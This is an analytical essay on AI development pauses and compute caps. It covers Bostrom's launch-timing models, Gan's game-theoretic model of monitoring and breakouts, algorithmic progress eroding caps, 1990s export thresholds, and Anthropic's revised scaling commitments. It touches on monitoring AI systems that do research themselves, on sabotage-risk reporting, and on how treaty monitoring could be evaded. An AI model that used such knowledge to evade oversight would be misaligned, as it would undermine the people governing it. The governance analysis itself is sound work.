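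MIRI's researchers accept part of this. Their draft forbids training above 10^24 FLOP, the amount Barnett thinks will one day be enough for human-level AI. They also estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and the researchers don't think it would be right to monitor those. So the draft also restricts research on better algorithms. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and they would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

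That would be a serious intrusion on those researchers, but a much smaller one than making every citizen wear a collar. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that existing institutions have held back several technologies for a long time. Regulation has almost ended trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, is not explicitly illegal, but opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research on it. AI is easier to regulate in some ways, because only a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of chip production. Algorithmic progress should also slow once money and talented people move to other fields.

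Astral Codex Ten points out that California has come close to banning new houses without becoming a police state. But a half-built house is harder to hide than AI research. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* concedes that AI researchers can work remotely and that anyone with a copy of a finished system can send it abroad in minutes.

The essay's historical evidence covers pauses of about fifty years, and it acknowledges having much less evidence about pauses of a thousand years. This resolves much of the apparent disagreement. Barnett's estimate concerns delays of more than ten years, which ordinary regulation could produce. He brings up a police state only when he asks what would sustain a much longer pause, and he doesn't find it particularly plausible that humanity would never build advanced AI.

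One commenter on Barnett's essay thinks people and states would almost certainly resume AI development rather than accept tyranny to maintain a pause. Astral Codex Ten calls the fear of world dictatorship silly, because global treaties usually fail for other reasons, such as countries not signing them or the terms not working. MIRI's researchers say the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, since perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling the first superintelligence.

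These replies make a global police state look unlikely. They don't fully answer Belrose, because even a small chance of permanent tyranny could matter a great deal. Belrose's worry applies most to governments convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone, since they might accept almost any means of preventing it.

### How long would it be worth waiting?

Bostrom considers how a pause could harm the people alive during it. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure.

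His simplest calculation counts only people alive now. He assumes they have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence. With it, they would have 1,400, the figure if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, then launching now is better than never launching when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. It does not follow that people should launch immediately, because the risk may fall if they wait. Bostrom's next model lets safety research reduce the risk each year while people go on dying at the usual rate. Under its assumptions, waiting remains worthwhile as long as:

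P > (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ)

- P is the current risk that a launch ends in catastrophe.
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- λ is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. A fall of 10 percent a year makes λ about 0.105.

The right-hand side is the risk at which waiting longer stops being worthwhile. The table lists this risk, then the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for three starting risks. For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the paper gives 14.3 years, but its model produces 31.4, so the table uses 31.4.

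| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Wait from 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
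| 99% | 0.5% | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

Very fast safety progress favours a short delay because the risk soon becomes tiny. Very slow progress also favours a short delay, or none, because another year of waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths in that year. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the longest wait in the table comes at a moderate rate of progress, 10 percent a year.

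If safety is nearly impossible to prove and research hardly reduces the risk, politicians may keep extending a pause, as Barnett's mechanism suggests. But in Bostrom's model, people alive today often gain little or nothing from the extra years under those conditions, which makes it harder to use Barnett's mechanism to justify a long pause.

But the model is sensitive to how people value the future. If they discount future years of life by 3 percent annually, a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 1 percent a year justifies waiting 29 years instead of launching at once. If the risk doesn't fall at all, the best choice under the model is never to launch. So a modest preference for the near future can change the model's result from no delay to a permanent ban. Bostrom shows that the effect reverses in both examples if life after superintelligence would be twice as good.

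A more detailed version assumes that safety research goes fastest just after a lab becomes able to build human-level AI, when researchers can test the real system. In Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls by 70 percent a year for about four months, then by 25 percent a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The best pause usually comes after a lab gains this ability and lasts from a few months to a few years.

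MIRI's researchers consider that too great a gamble. They grant that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they think alignment could easily take longer, and that the first human-level AIs might be uncontrollable or unable to solve the problem quickly. *AI pause: the case for ASAP* adds that governments can't stop at the precise moment researchers would choose. It argues that an early pause would make later ones easier, because the means to carry them out would already exist and people would know it could be done.

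### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom's models assume a single decision-maker can set the launch date, but he stresses that real governments could handle a pause badly. They might pause so early that people decide it was pointless and refuse another pause when they need one. The pause might exempt military projects or push AI work to less careful countries. It could also become what he calls a "de facto permaban", continuing indefinitely without anyone formally making it permanent.

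The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on the kind of pause. Bostrom worries least about a leading company using its lead to pause for extra safety work, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer than it should. He sees the greatest danger in a tightly enforced global ban, which would leave nowhere for AI development to continue.

Rivals outside an agreement put pressure on its members to resume, so a pause that covers more rivals is better at preventing a race but faces less pressure to end. No case in the historical comparison tests this, since none of the lasting civilian bans stopped the activity everywhere. The early pause on recombinant DNA came fairly close to doing so, and it ended because the scientists who followed it wanted to go back to work.

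### Can a halt be undone?

MIRI's researchers would rather prepare for a long halt and shorten it later if the problem turns out to be easy. Governments can end a pause that proves unnecessary, but nobody can reverse human extinction. This is a strong argument for accepting some risk of pausing too long.

The reversibility argument has limits. Ending a pause would not reverse the deaths that occurred during it. At the present rate, about 310 million people would die in five years, although a superintelligence would not save all of them and might kill everyone else. A halt may also become harder to reverse with time. Barnett imagines that after centuries under a stable global authority, people could come to see a lack of technological progress as natural and desirable. The difference in reversibility clearly favours caution about AI if a pause lasts a few years, but this is much less clear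 if it lasts centuries.

### The case for an indefinite halt

Some people want a pause with no end date. Anthony Aguirre has argued that humanity should never develop AI beyond certain levels, which Finke interprets as an agreement with no condition for ending it. If the danger is inherent in the technology, a ban has not failed just because it lasts as long as the danger does.

Most supporters of an indefinite halt, including Toby Ord, do not argue that superintelligence should never be built. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known advocates of a global ban, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity do it safely. But an indefinite halt would stay in place unless people chose to end it.

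Life without superintelligence might also be perfectly good. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* expects science and living standards to keep improving, as they did after nuclear power stalled. Astral Codex Ten estimates a more than 50 percent chance of death or serious decline within a century if nobody ever builds advanced AI, compared with about a 20 percent chance that AI destroys the world. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* replies that none of the dangers behind the higher estimate, such as engineered pandemics and economic stagnation, seems anywhere near that likely.

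That reply is persuasive about each danger on its own, though several moderate dangers could still add up. Even so, supporters of an indefinite halt need some way to notice if the danger from AI has passed. Otherwise they could end up defending a ban that is no longer needed by their own standards.

### Do people disagree about facts or about values?

Manheim concluded from the 2023 debate that most disagreement about pausing was over predictions. People who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, and most of those who didn't expect this were open to evidence that particular systems were safe.

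An exchange under Barnett's essay supports this. Barnett put the chance of human extinction within a century at about 65 percent if AIs did not care about people at all. A critic who was much more worried about AI gave a slightly lower figure. They disagreed mainly about whether AIs would in fact care, which Barnett thought likely because companies would train them to. If evidence gathered during a pause settled that question, many people on both sides could agree about when to resume.

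It would not settle the dispute between Bostrom and Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's models count only people alive today and ignore what those people want. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000.

Bostrom's earlier work shows how much the choice of values matters. As Barnett recounts, Bostrom once calculated that a delay of more than ten million years could be justified if it cut extinction risk by one percentage point. That calculation gave full weight to future generations, whom the 2026 paper explicitly leaves out.

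Häggström also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. This requirement would make a halt harder to end, because scientists could solve alignment and still fail to persuade the public. Barnett would see that outcome as a safety measure turning into an indefinite ban, while Häggström would see it as most people having refused consent.

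## What builds up while an AI pause or compute cap is in force?

Chips, algorithms and training data can all improve while a limit on AI is in force. These improvements shorten the time anyone breaking the limit needs to pull ahead, and developers can use them all at once when the limit ends. Under a full AI pause, improvements in all three accumulate unused. Under a compute cap, developers can use better algorithms and data as they arrive, so the unused improvements are mostly in chips.

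### Chips, algorithms and data

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates how fast the main ingredients of AI progress have been growing. Multiplying these growth rates gives the growth in effective compute, which is actual compute times the gain from better methods. The last column extends the rates over five years.

| | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5× | 8× |
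| Spending on compute | 2.5× | 98× |
| Better algorithms | 3× | 243× |
| All three together | 11× | 180,000× |

For a five-year pause, the last column is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 came to almost $10 billion. If that grew 98-fold, one company would be spending almost $4 trillion a year. A pause would also remove one of the main reasons to buy chips. But existing AI systems would stay in use, and the chips that serve customers can also train models, so the stock of chips usable for training would probably keep growing.

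AI systems now do part of the work of finding better algorithms. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the speed-up. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If existing models stay in use during a pause, they can keep doing this research unless the agreement forbids it.

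*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research could keep accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers. It does in 49 percent of the simulations, and the largest uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves. The model leaves out the compute that researchers need for training and experiments. A pause would restrict that compute, so the chance of continued acceleration during a pause is probably below 49 percent.

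Much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), citing as part of his evidence that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that label data for AI labs, each have revenue of around $1 billion. People could still collect and clean data during a halt to training.

Some algorithmic improvements help little until developers can train at a larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates that in tiny training runs of 10^16 FLOP, ten years of better algorithms may have produced only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware. The gains from algorithms are far greater in large runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works out an extreme case in which AI stops improving once compute stops growing, however good the new algorithms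 are. Those algorithms would then all take effect together when larger runs resumed. So the more progress depends on scale, the more slowly a cap weakens, but the bigger the jump when it ends. The same paper adds that researchers facing a long limit might learn to get more out of small runs.

### Has any other technology jumped after a pause?

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* gives the short answer "No". The author searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where steady growth was followed by a pause imposed from outside, and then by a burst of growth because inputs had kept improving. The graphs came from a 135-entry database of costs and production and from 21 case studies of possible sudden jumps.

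The closest match was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939 as industry turned to the war, and it made little progress until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and in 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds rose very quickly for two years, then paused again without quite reaching the old trend.

Fibre-optic cables fit the expected curve better, with slow progress followed by a rapid return to trend. But progress slowed for a technical reason, as the next generation of cable needed three changes at once. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts as physicists replaced one design with another. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and fully lifted the ban in 1933, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that costs fell suddenly.

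AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments tend to extend bans or replace them with other rules. Investors and skilled workers leave a field when a ban makes its future doubtful, and the workers are slow to return. A pause can also slow progress in the inputs if the banned technology was a major source of demand for them, as AI is for advanced chips.

Two of these reasons are good grounds for doubting that a jump would follow an AI pause. The first is less reassuring, because if governments never fully lift the pause, they avoid an overhang but the other fear comes true, that a temporary pause becomes permanent.

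The survey is also weaker evidence than its several hundred graphs make it seem. AI Impacts doesn't count the technologies whose main input kept improving while something outside held them back, and there were probably very few. A reader points out in a comment on the AI Impacts page that many technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, while AI may depend on compute that keeps getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses. The discussion at *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a copy of the survey on another site, includes a concession that something similar may have happened to the US navy between the world wars, though not to the other great powers' navies. The nuclear tests of 1961 and 1962, which drew on designs the laboratories had been unable to test, look like another partial case.

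### Compute growth and the response window

Even if no jump follows a pause, growing compute could make the pause harder to keep. Gan models this with two countries. The leader is six months ahead of the follower, and each country's progress depends on its research compute:

speed of progress = research productivity × √(research compute)

Research productivity rises as AI becomes more capable. Research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so if compute doubles every six months, research capacity doubles only once a year.

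The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the gap each month and at first accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower soon has less to copy and must rely on its own slower research. In a simplified version where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the time it needs to catch up is:

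T = ln(1 + u) / δ

- δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.
- u is how much faster diffusion is than the follower's own research when the leader stops.

With u at 3.9 and δ at about 0.13, a six-month lead takes 12 months to close, which is also the catch-up time the full model starts from.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding chips. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause therefore has more compute and closes the gap sooner. Its catch-up time is 12 months if it starts cheating when the pause begins and 5.74 months if it starts two years in. The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus any delay in restarting its own programme. The main example assumes no delay.

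Monitoring has to make up for the lost time, and it costs money. In Gan's example each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other doesn't respond, 1.0 if they race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. An agreement can hold only if monitoring meets two conditions:

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w ≈ 0.383 / w

27m ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

- m is the monthly rate at which inspectors would discover a breakout.
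- w is the response window in months.
- 27 is the cost of each unit of monitoring to each country.

Under the top condition, a country does not benefit from cheating, and under the lower one, the burden of monitoring is no greater than the country's benefit from avoiding a race. Both conditions can hold only while the window is at least 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed, as a share of the most a country would pay for | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
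|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 57% | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 67% | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 80% | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 97% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 120% | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that no level of monitoring meets both conditions. At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but they would cost so much that each country would do better by racing, which is worth 1.0.

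In this model, the least monitoring that would deter cheating by making it unprofitable would still let a breakout succeed 68 percent of the time. A government that would accept only a 10 percent chance of a successful breakout would need about six times as much monitoring at the start. That is over three times what either country would pay for, so the agreement could never begin.

### What moves the date?

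Gan first considers an agreement that also commits both countries to the same safety research. In a simulated 36-month pause, this cuts the chance of a catastrophe by about a third. Applying the same cut to the example raises the value of keeping the pause from 2.5 to 2.6 and lowers the shortest workable window to 5.44 months. The agreement can then hold until month 25.5.

Halving the cost of monitoring lowers the shortest workable window to 3.45 months and moves the date to month 31.8. From then on, a cheat would need longer to catch up than the example's 36-month pause has left to run, so the model no longer applies, but the agreement does not fail at that point. If monitoring costs twice the original amount, the agreement can't hold even at the start. At the original cost, the date falls to month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart its programme.

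Plan A's pause is much longer, at five years. Extending Gan's equations over that period with the same compute growth gives a catch-up time of about 3.5 months after three years and 2 months after four. Even with both cheaper monitoring and matched safety research, the agreement would stop holding at about month 42 of 60.

Most of the inputs behind these dates are assumptions. Gan acknowledges that the values placed on survival and strategic control aren't based on evidence, and chose the monitoring cost for illustration. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgments. The example also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If growing compute shortens that window too, the date can fall from month 18.9 to month 12.4. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months and the agreement can't start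 at the original monitoring cost.

The model's idea of a decisive breakout, in which a country that is overtaken loses its position, is also open to question. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the start of a three-year pause and meets no response overtakes the leader. After restarting, the leader still wins the race, reaching AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain at month 39.6. The shrinking window matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to disable its rival's programme.

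The result depends heavily on compute growth. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which is close to the recent trend, but spending would probably grow more slowly during a pause. If compute grew 1.5-fold a year, a rough recalculation from the same 12-month starting point moves the date from month 18.9 to about month 55. An agreement that limited the *number* of chips would therefore help a five-year pause much more than one that only limited their use, though it would also make ordinary AI services scarcer.

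### How a compute cap ages

A fixed compute cap permits more capable models every year. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, after five years a developer could train a model under the same cap that would once have needed 243 (3^5) times as much compute. To hold ability constant over those five years, governments would have to lower a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. That is below 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft starts to require approval and monitoring.

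The threefold rate now looks low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a rate slightly above that range. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6-fold, but with the data and model size held fixed.

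| Yearly fall in compute needed | Effective compute under a fixed cap after five years | Cap that would hold ability constant (FLOP) | Time until a 10^22 FLOP run matches a 10^24 run today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 10× | 10^23 | 10 years |
| 2× | 32× | 3 × 10^22 | 6.6 years |
| 3× | 243× | 4 × 10^21 | 4.2 years |
| 10× | 100,000× | 10^19 | 2 years |
| 50× | 300 million× | 3 × 10^15 | 14 months |
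| 60× | 800 million× | 1 × 10^15 | 13 months |

Epoch AI's best guess is that the cap would have to fall to 10^19 FLOP. No government could enforce a cap that low, because a single modern AI chip can perform that many operations in less than a day.

The high rates may not last for five years, though, and researchers have measured them badly. One common method is to find models of similar ability and compare how much compute each used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets estimates from 2× to 400× a year this way, with a median of 10×, and calls the method "quite unreliable". Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, a fivefold gain in one month compounds to an absurd 5^12, or 244 million, times a year.

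Some of the measured progress also comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability for about 3 percent of the compute. But distillation only helps small models catch up with large ones that already exist. Under a cap, permitted models might quickly approach the best existing AI and then improve much more slowly. This would weaken a cap set well below the frontier, as MIRI's is, but a cap could still help prevent AI more capable than today's best.

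A fixed cap in effect expires slowly. The limit formally continues by default, but it restricts less each year unless somebody lowers it. If lowering it required the consent of both the United States and China, either one could gradually free itself from the cap by refusing.

### Limits on research

MIRI's main remedy is to restrict research into better algorithms. Its draft treaty would also restrict work that makes cheating harder to detect, such as improvements to distributed training, which spreads a single training run across many small sites.

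In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) thinks governments would probably need some limits of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. Barnett, who works at MIRI, is not the Matthew Barnett who warned about an indefinite pause. Peter Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can withdraw a method once others know it. By contrast, inspectors could repair a failure in chip monitoring.

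Small, unmonitored computers are one reason a cap needs this support. MIRI's draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each manages about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, they could together perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. The draft would forbid a run of that size without approval, but nobody would be monitoring the chips. If training efficiency triples each year, within a year and a half that much compute would achieve what takes 10^24 FLOP today.

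The limits would be hard to enforce. Peter Barnett notes that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments may not let inspectors into classified programmes even if those programmes comply with the limits. A government would struggle to recruit top researchers in secret while only a few people can advance the frontier, but it would no longer need them if AI systems could do the research themselves. Inspectors would then have to check what existing models were working on, as well as what people were training. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this problem has already begun.

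MIRI's researchers accept that their agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. The research limits would also make permitted AI services more expensive, because better algorithms make AI cheaper to run as well as more capable. Safety research is also hard to separate from capabilities research, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful too. If the rules discouraged safety research, the pause would lose much of its purpose. Even so, it would be unwise to rely on a long compute cap without research limits, because such a cap depends on algorithmic progress being near the bottom of the estimates.

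### The export thresholds of the 1990s

The United States had a similar problem with its controls on computer exports. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers to countries such as China and Russia if the machines exceeded a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). According to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, presidents revised the threshold seven times from 1993 to January 2002. It rose nearly a thousandfold, or about 2.4-fold a year.

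The early increases in the threshold removed most of the licensing. GAO reported that the government raised the threshold for most exports from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS in January 1996, and that the number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. By August 2000 the threshold for countries like Russia and China was 28,000, and in January 2002 it rose from 85,000 to 190,000.

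It made sense to keep raising the threshold because, as computers improved, a fixed one would have covered more and more ordinary machines. The Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) called adjusting the controls a high priority for this reason.

But the government did not check carefully whether each increase was safe. The 2002 increase began with a letter from an industry coalition. The White House told Congress that servers with the new speed would soon be widely available from ten companies, but GAO found that only one of the ten was making such a server. The White House also gave little analysis of what foreign armed forces could do with the computers, although the law required it. The State Department argued that the controls no longer worked because buyers could link smaller computers together, but a Defense Department study had concluded that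 linked computers were not equivalent to a single large one.

Governments raised the export threshold so that it would keep covering only the fastest computers, but they would have to lower an AI training cap to keep covering the same abilities. As chips got cheaper, more companies would reach the cap each year and lobby to raise it. Industry won increases in the export threshold in the 1990s even without a strong case, and officials trying to lower an AI cap would face the same kind of pressure.

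The metric used to set a cap can also become outdated. By 2002, government and industry officials had told GAO that MTOPS no longer captured what computers could do. Training FLOP has a similar weakness, because developers can also make a model more capable by letting it work longer on each question.

### The case for a gradual restart

If a pause ended all at once, models might advance through several levels of ability before anyone had studied the first. A gradual restart would raise the limit in steps, with time to test models at each one. This would spread out the effects of the overhang without removing it.

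Releasing the built-up compute gradually could take years. Suppose a five-year pause leaves labs with a thousand times the compute they had at the start, and governments then raise the limit fourfold every six months. If the stock of chips has stopped growing, the limit reaches it in two and a half years. If the stock keeps doubling every six months, that takes five years, as long as the pause.

Gan's simulations suggest restarting development before the response window gets too short. If both countries race from the start, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 percent. A shared pause with safety research lowers it to 27 percent after one year, 7 percent after two and 2.3 percent after three. A fourth year lowers it only to 1.5 percent, so waiting longer helps less while breakout gets easier. These figures assume that the first country to finish makes the other's AI safe too. Without that assumption,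 a two-year pause still leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe, and the case for restarting on this schedule is much weaker.

A country should not restart AI development slowly while its rival moves at full speed. Gan simulates a leader that slows down whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling, while the follower does not slow down. The leader's own AI becomes safer, but the combined chance of a catastrophe rises from 80 to 97 percent because the follower catches up when both countries' systems are most dangerous. A gradual restart therefore needs almost as much monitoring as the pause did.

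Uncertainty about overhang is a reason to restart gradually. If AI Impacts is right that progress will resume slowly, a limit that rises in steps will rarely hold anyone back, but if the stored-up chips and methods produce a jump, the steps will matter a great deal. The main drawback is that each step gives opponents of AI another chance to delay the end of the pause, unless the increases happen by default.

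## What happens when a commitment depends on a capability threshold?

Companies have so far tended to rewrite commitments tied to AI capability before they became very restrictive. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards, and dropped the promise in February 2026 without ever invoking it. Microsoft stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, but the two companies replaced that test with fixed dates. OpenAI did act on a threshold in August 2026, but it assessed its own safeguards and released the model within weeks.

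A commitment can use a capability threshold in three ways:

- *The limit starts at the threshold.* OpenAI's 2025 safety framework commits it to halt development if a model reaches "critical" abilities, until strong safeguards are in place.
- *The limit ends at the threshold.* OpenAI owed Microsoft access to its technology only until it reached AGI.
- *The limit lifts when safety evidence catches up.* Under a checkpoint that Amodei proposed in September 2026, a model with a dangerous capability could proceed only with certified evidence of its alignment.

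These designs give developers different reasons to misreport. A developer has reason to deny that its model has crossed a threshold that starts a limit, and to claim that it has crossed one that ends a limit. If a model's progress depends on safety evidence, its developer has reason to overstate the strength of that evidence.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, matched levels of AI ability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, deals mainly with the risk that people of modest means could use AI to make chemical or biological weapons. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Eleven other companies later adopted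 similar frameworks.

People now disagree about how firm the promise was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, describes it as implied. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* supports this reading, saying that the safety levels "implicitly" required Anthropic to pause training. But Anthropic's 2023 promise to "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" is hard to read as merely implied. Bernie Sanders quotes that promise in a letter that Mowshowitz reproduces in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

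The policy also had an escape clause. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. This made the promise depend on what rivals did, but the clause was in a footnote and many readers thought the promise was binding.

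The policy did change Anthropic's behaviour. The company turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, although it was not sure that its models had crossed the threshold. That same month it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's threshold for automated research covered a model that could fully do the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to make a case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and more subjective than it would like.

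Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced this threshold with a higher one, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which met part of what the old threshold would have required. But it raised the threshold just as its models were getting close to the old one.

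### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said they saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

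In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong argument that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that more powerful models were out before they finished.
- Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness.
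- One company might be unable to meet the highest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND called its top standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible".

Karnofsky adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Competition was easy to foresee in 2023. But Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models reached the capability levels that required demanding safeguards, the world would see the danger and governments would help implement the ones no company could manage alone. That didn't happen, so the company was left with a commitment it had never expected to meet by itself.

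The new policy still requires delay in some situations. All of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach the new research threshold.

| Situation | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Yes, until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Rivals are close, and all of them can make strong safety arguments | Yes, until its own safeguards are as good |
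| Rivals are close, and at least one can't make a strong safety argument | No |

The policy does not state the last row, but it follows from what the other two leave out. It also describes what people mean by an AI race. Anthropic has therefore promised to wait when waiting is fairly safe for its business, but has kept its freedom to continue in the race that worries it most.

According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders considered this a broken commitment, and some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund were also critical at first. They feared that Anthropic would become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies would copy the retreat. They also point out that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, which a published report is not.

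Some people came to accept the change to Anthropic's pause commitment, partly because they had always doubted that the company would really pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. That is reasonable, but it also means that the best-known capability commitment in the industry was never much of a guarantee.

Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause when it chooses. On 30 November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors do not seem to have expected the delay to cost much, though one day's trading is weak evidence. Holding back a release costs the company less than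 stopping training because it can keep working on the model in the meantime.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Other companies' policies have similar escape clauses. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework says the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

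Meta's commitment has a less obvious way out. In 2025 the company promised to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" threshold if it could not reduce the risk. But a model was critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Once a rival had released something equally dangerous, Meta's model would arguably no longer meet that condition, and the promise to stop would not apply.

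Companies are more willing to make commitments if they can loosen them when a competitor ignores the danger. But this means a single company that ignores the danger can loosen everyone else's commitments. The 1936 naval treaty had a similar clause, and when Japan rejected the new limit on battleship guns, the limit went back up for everyone.

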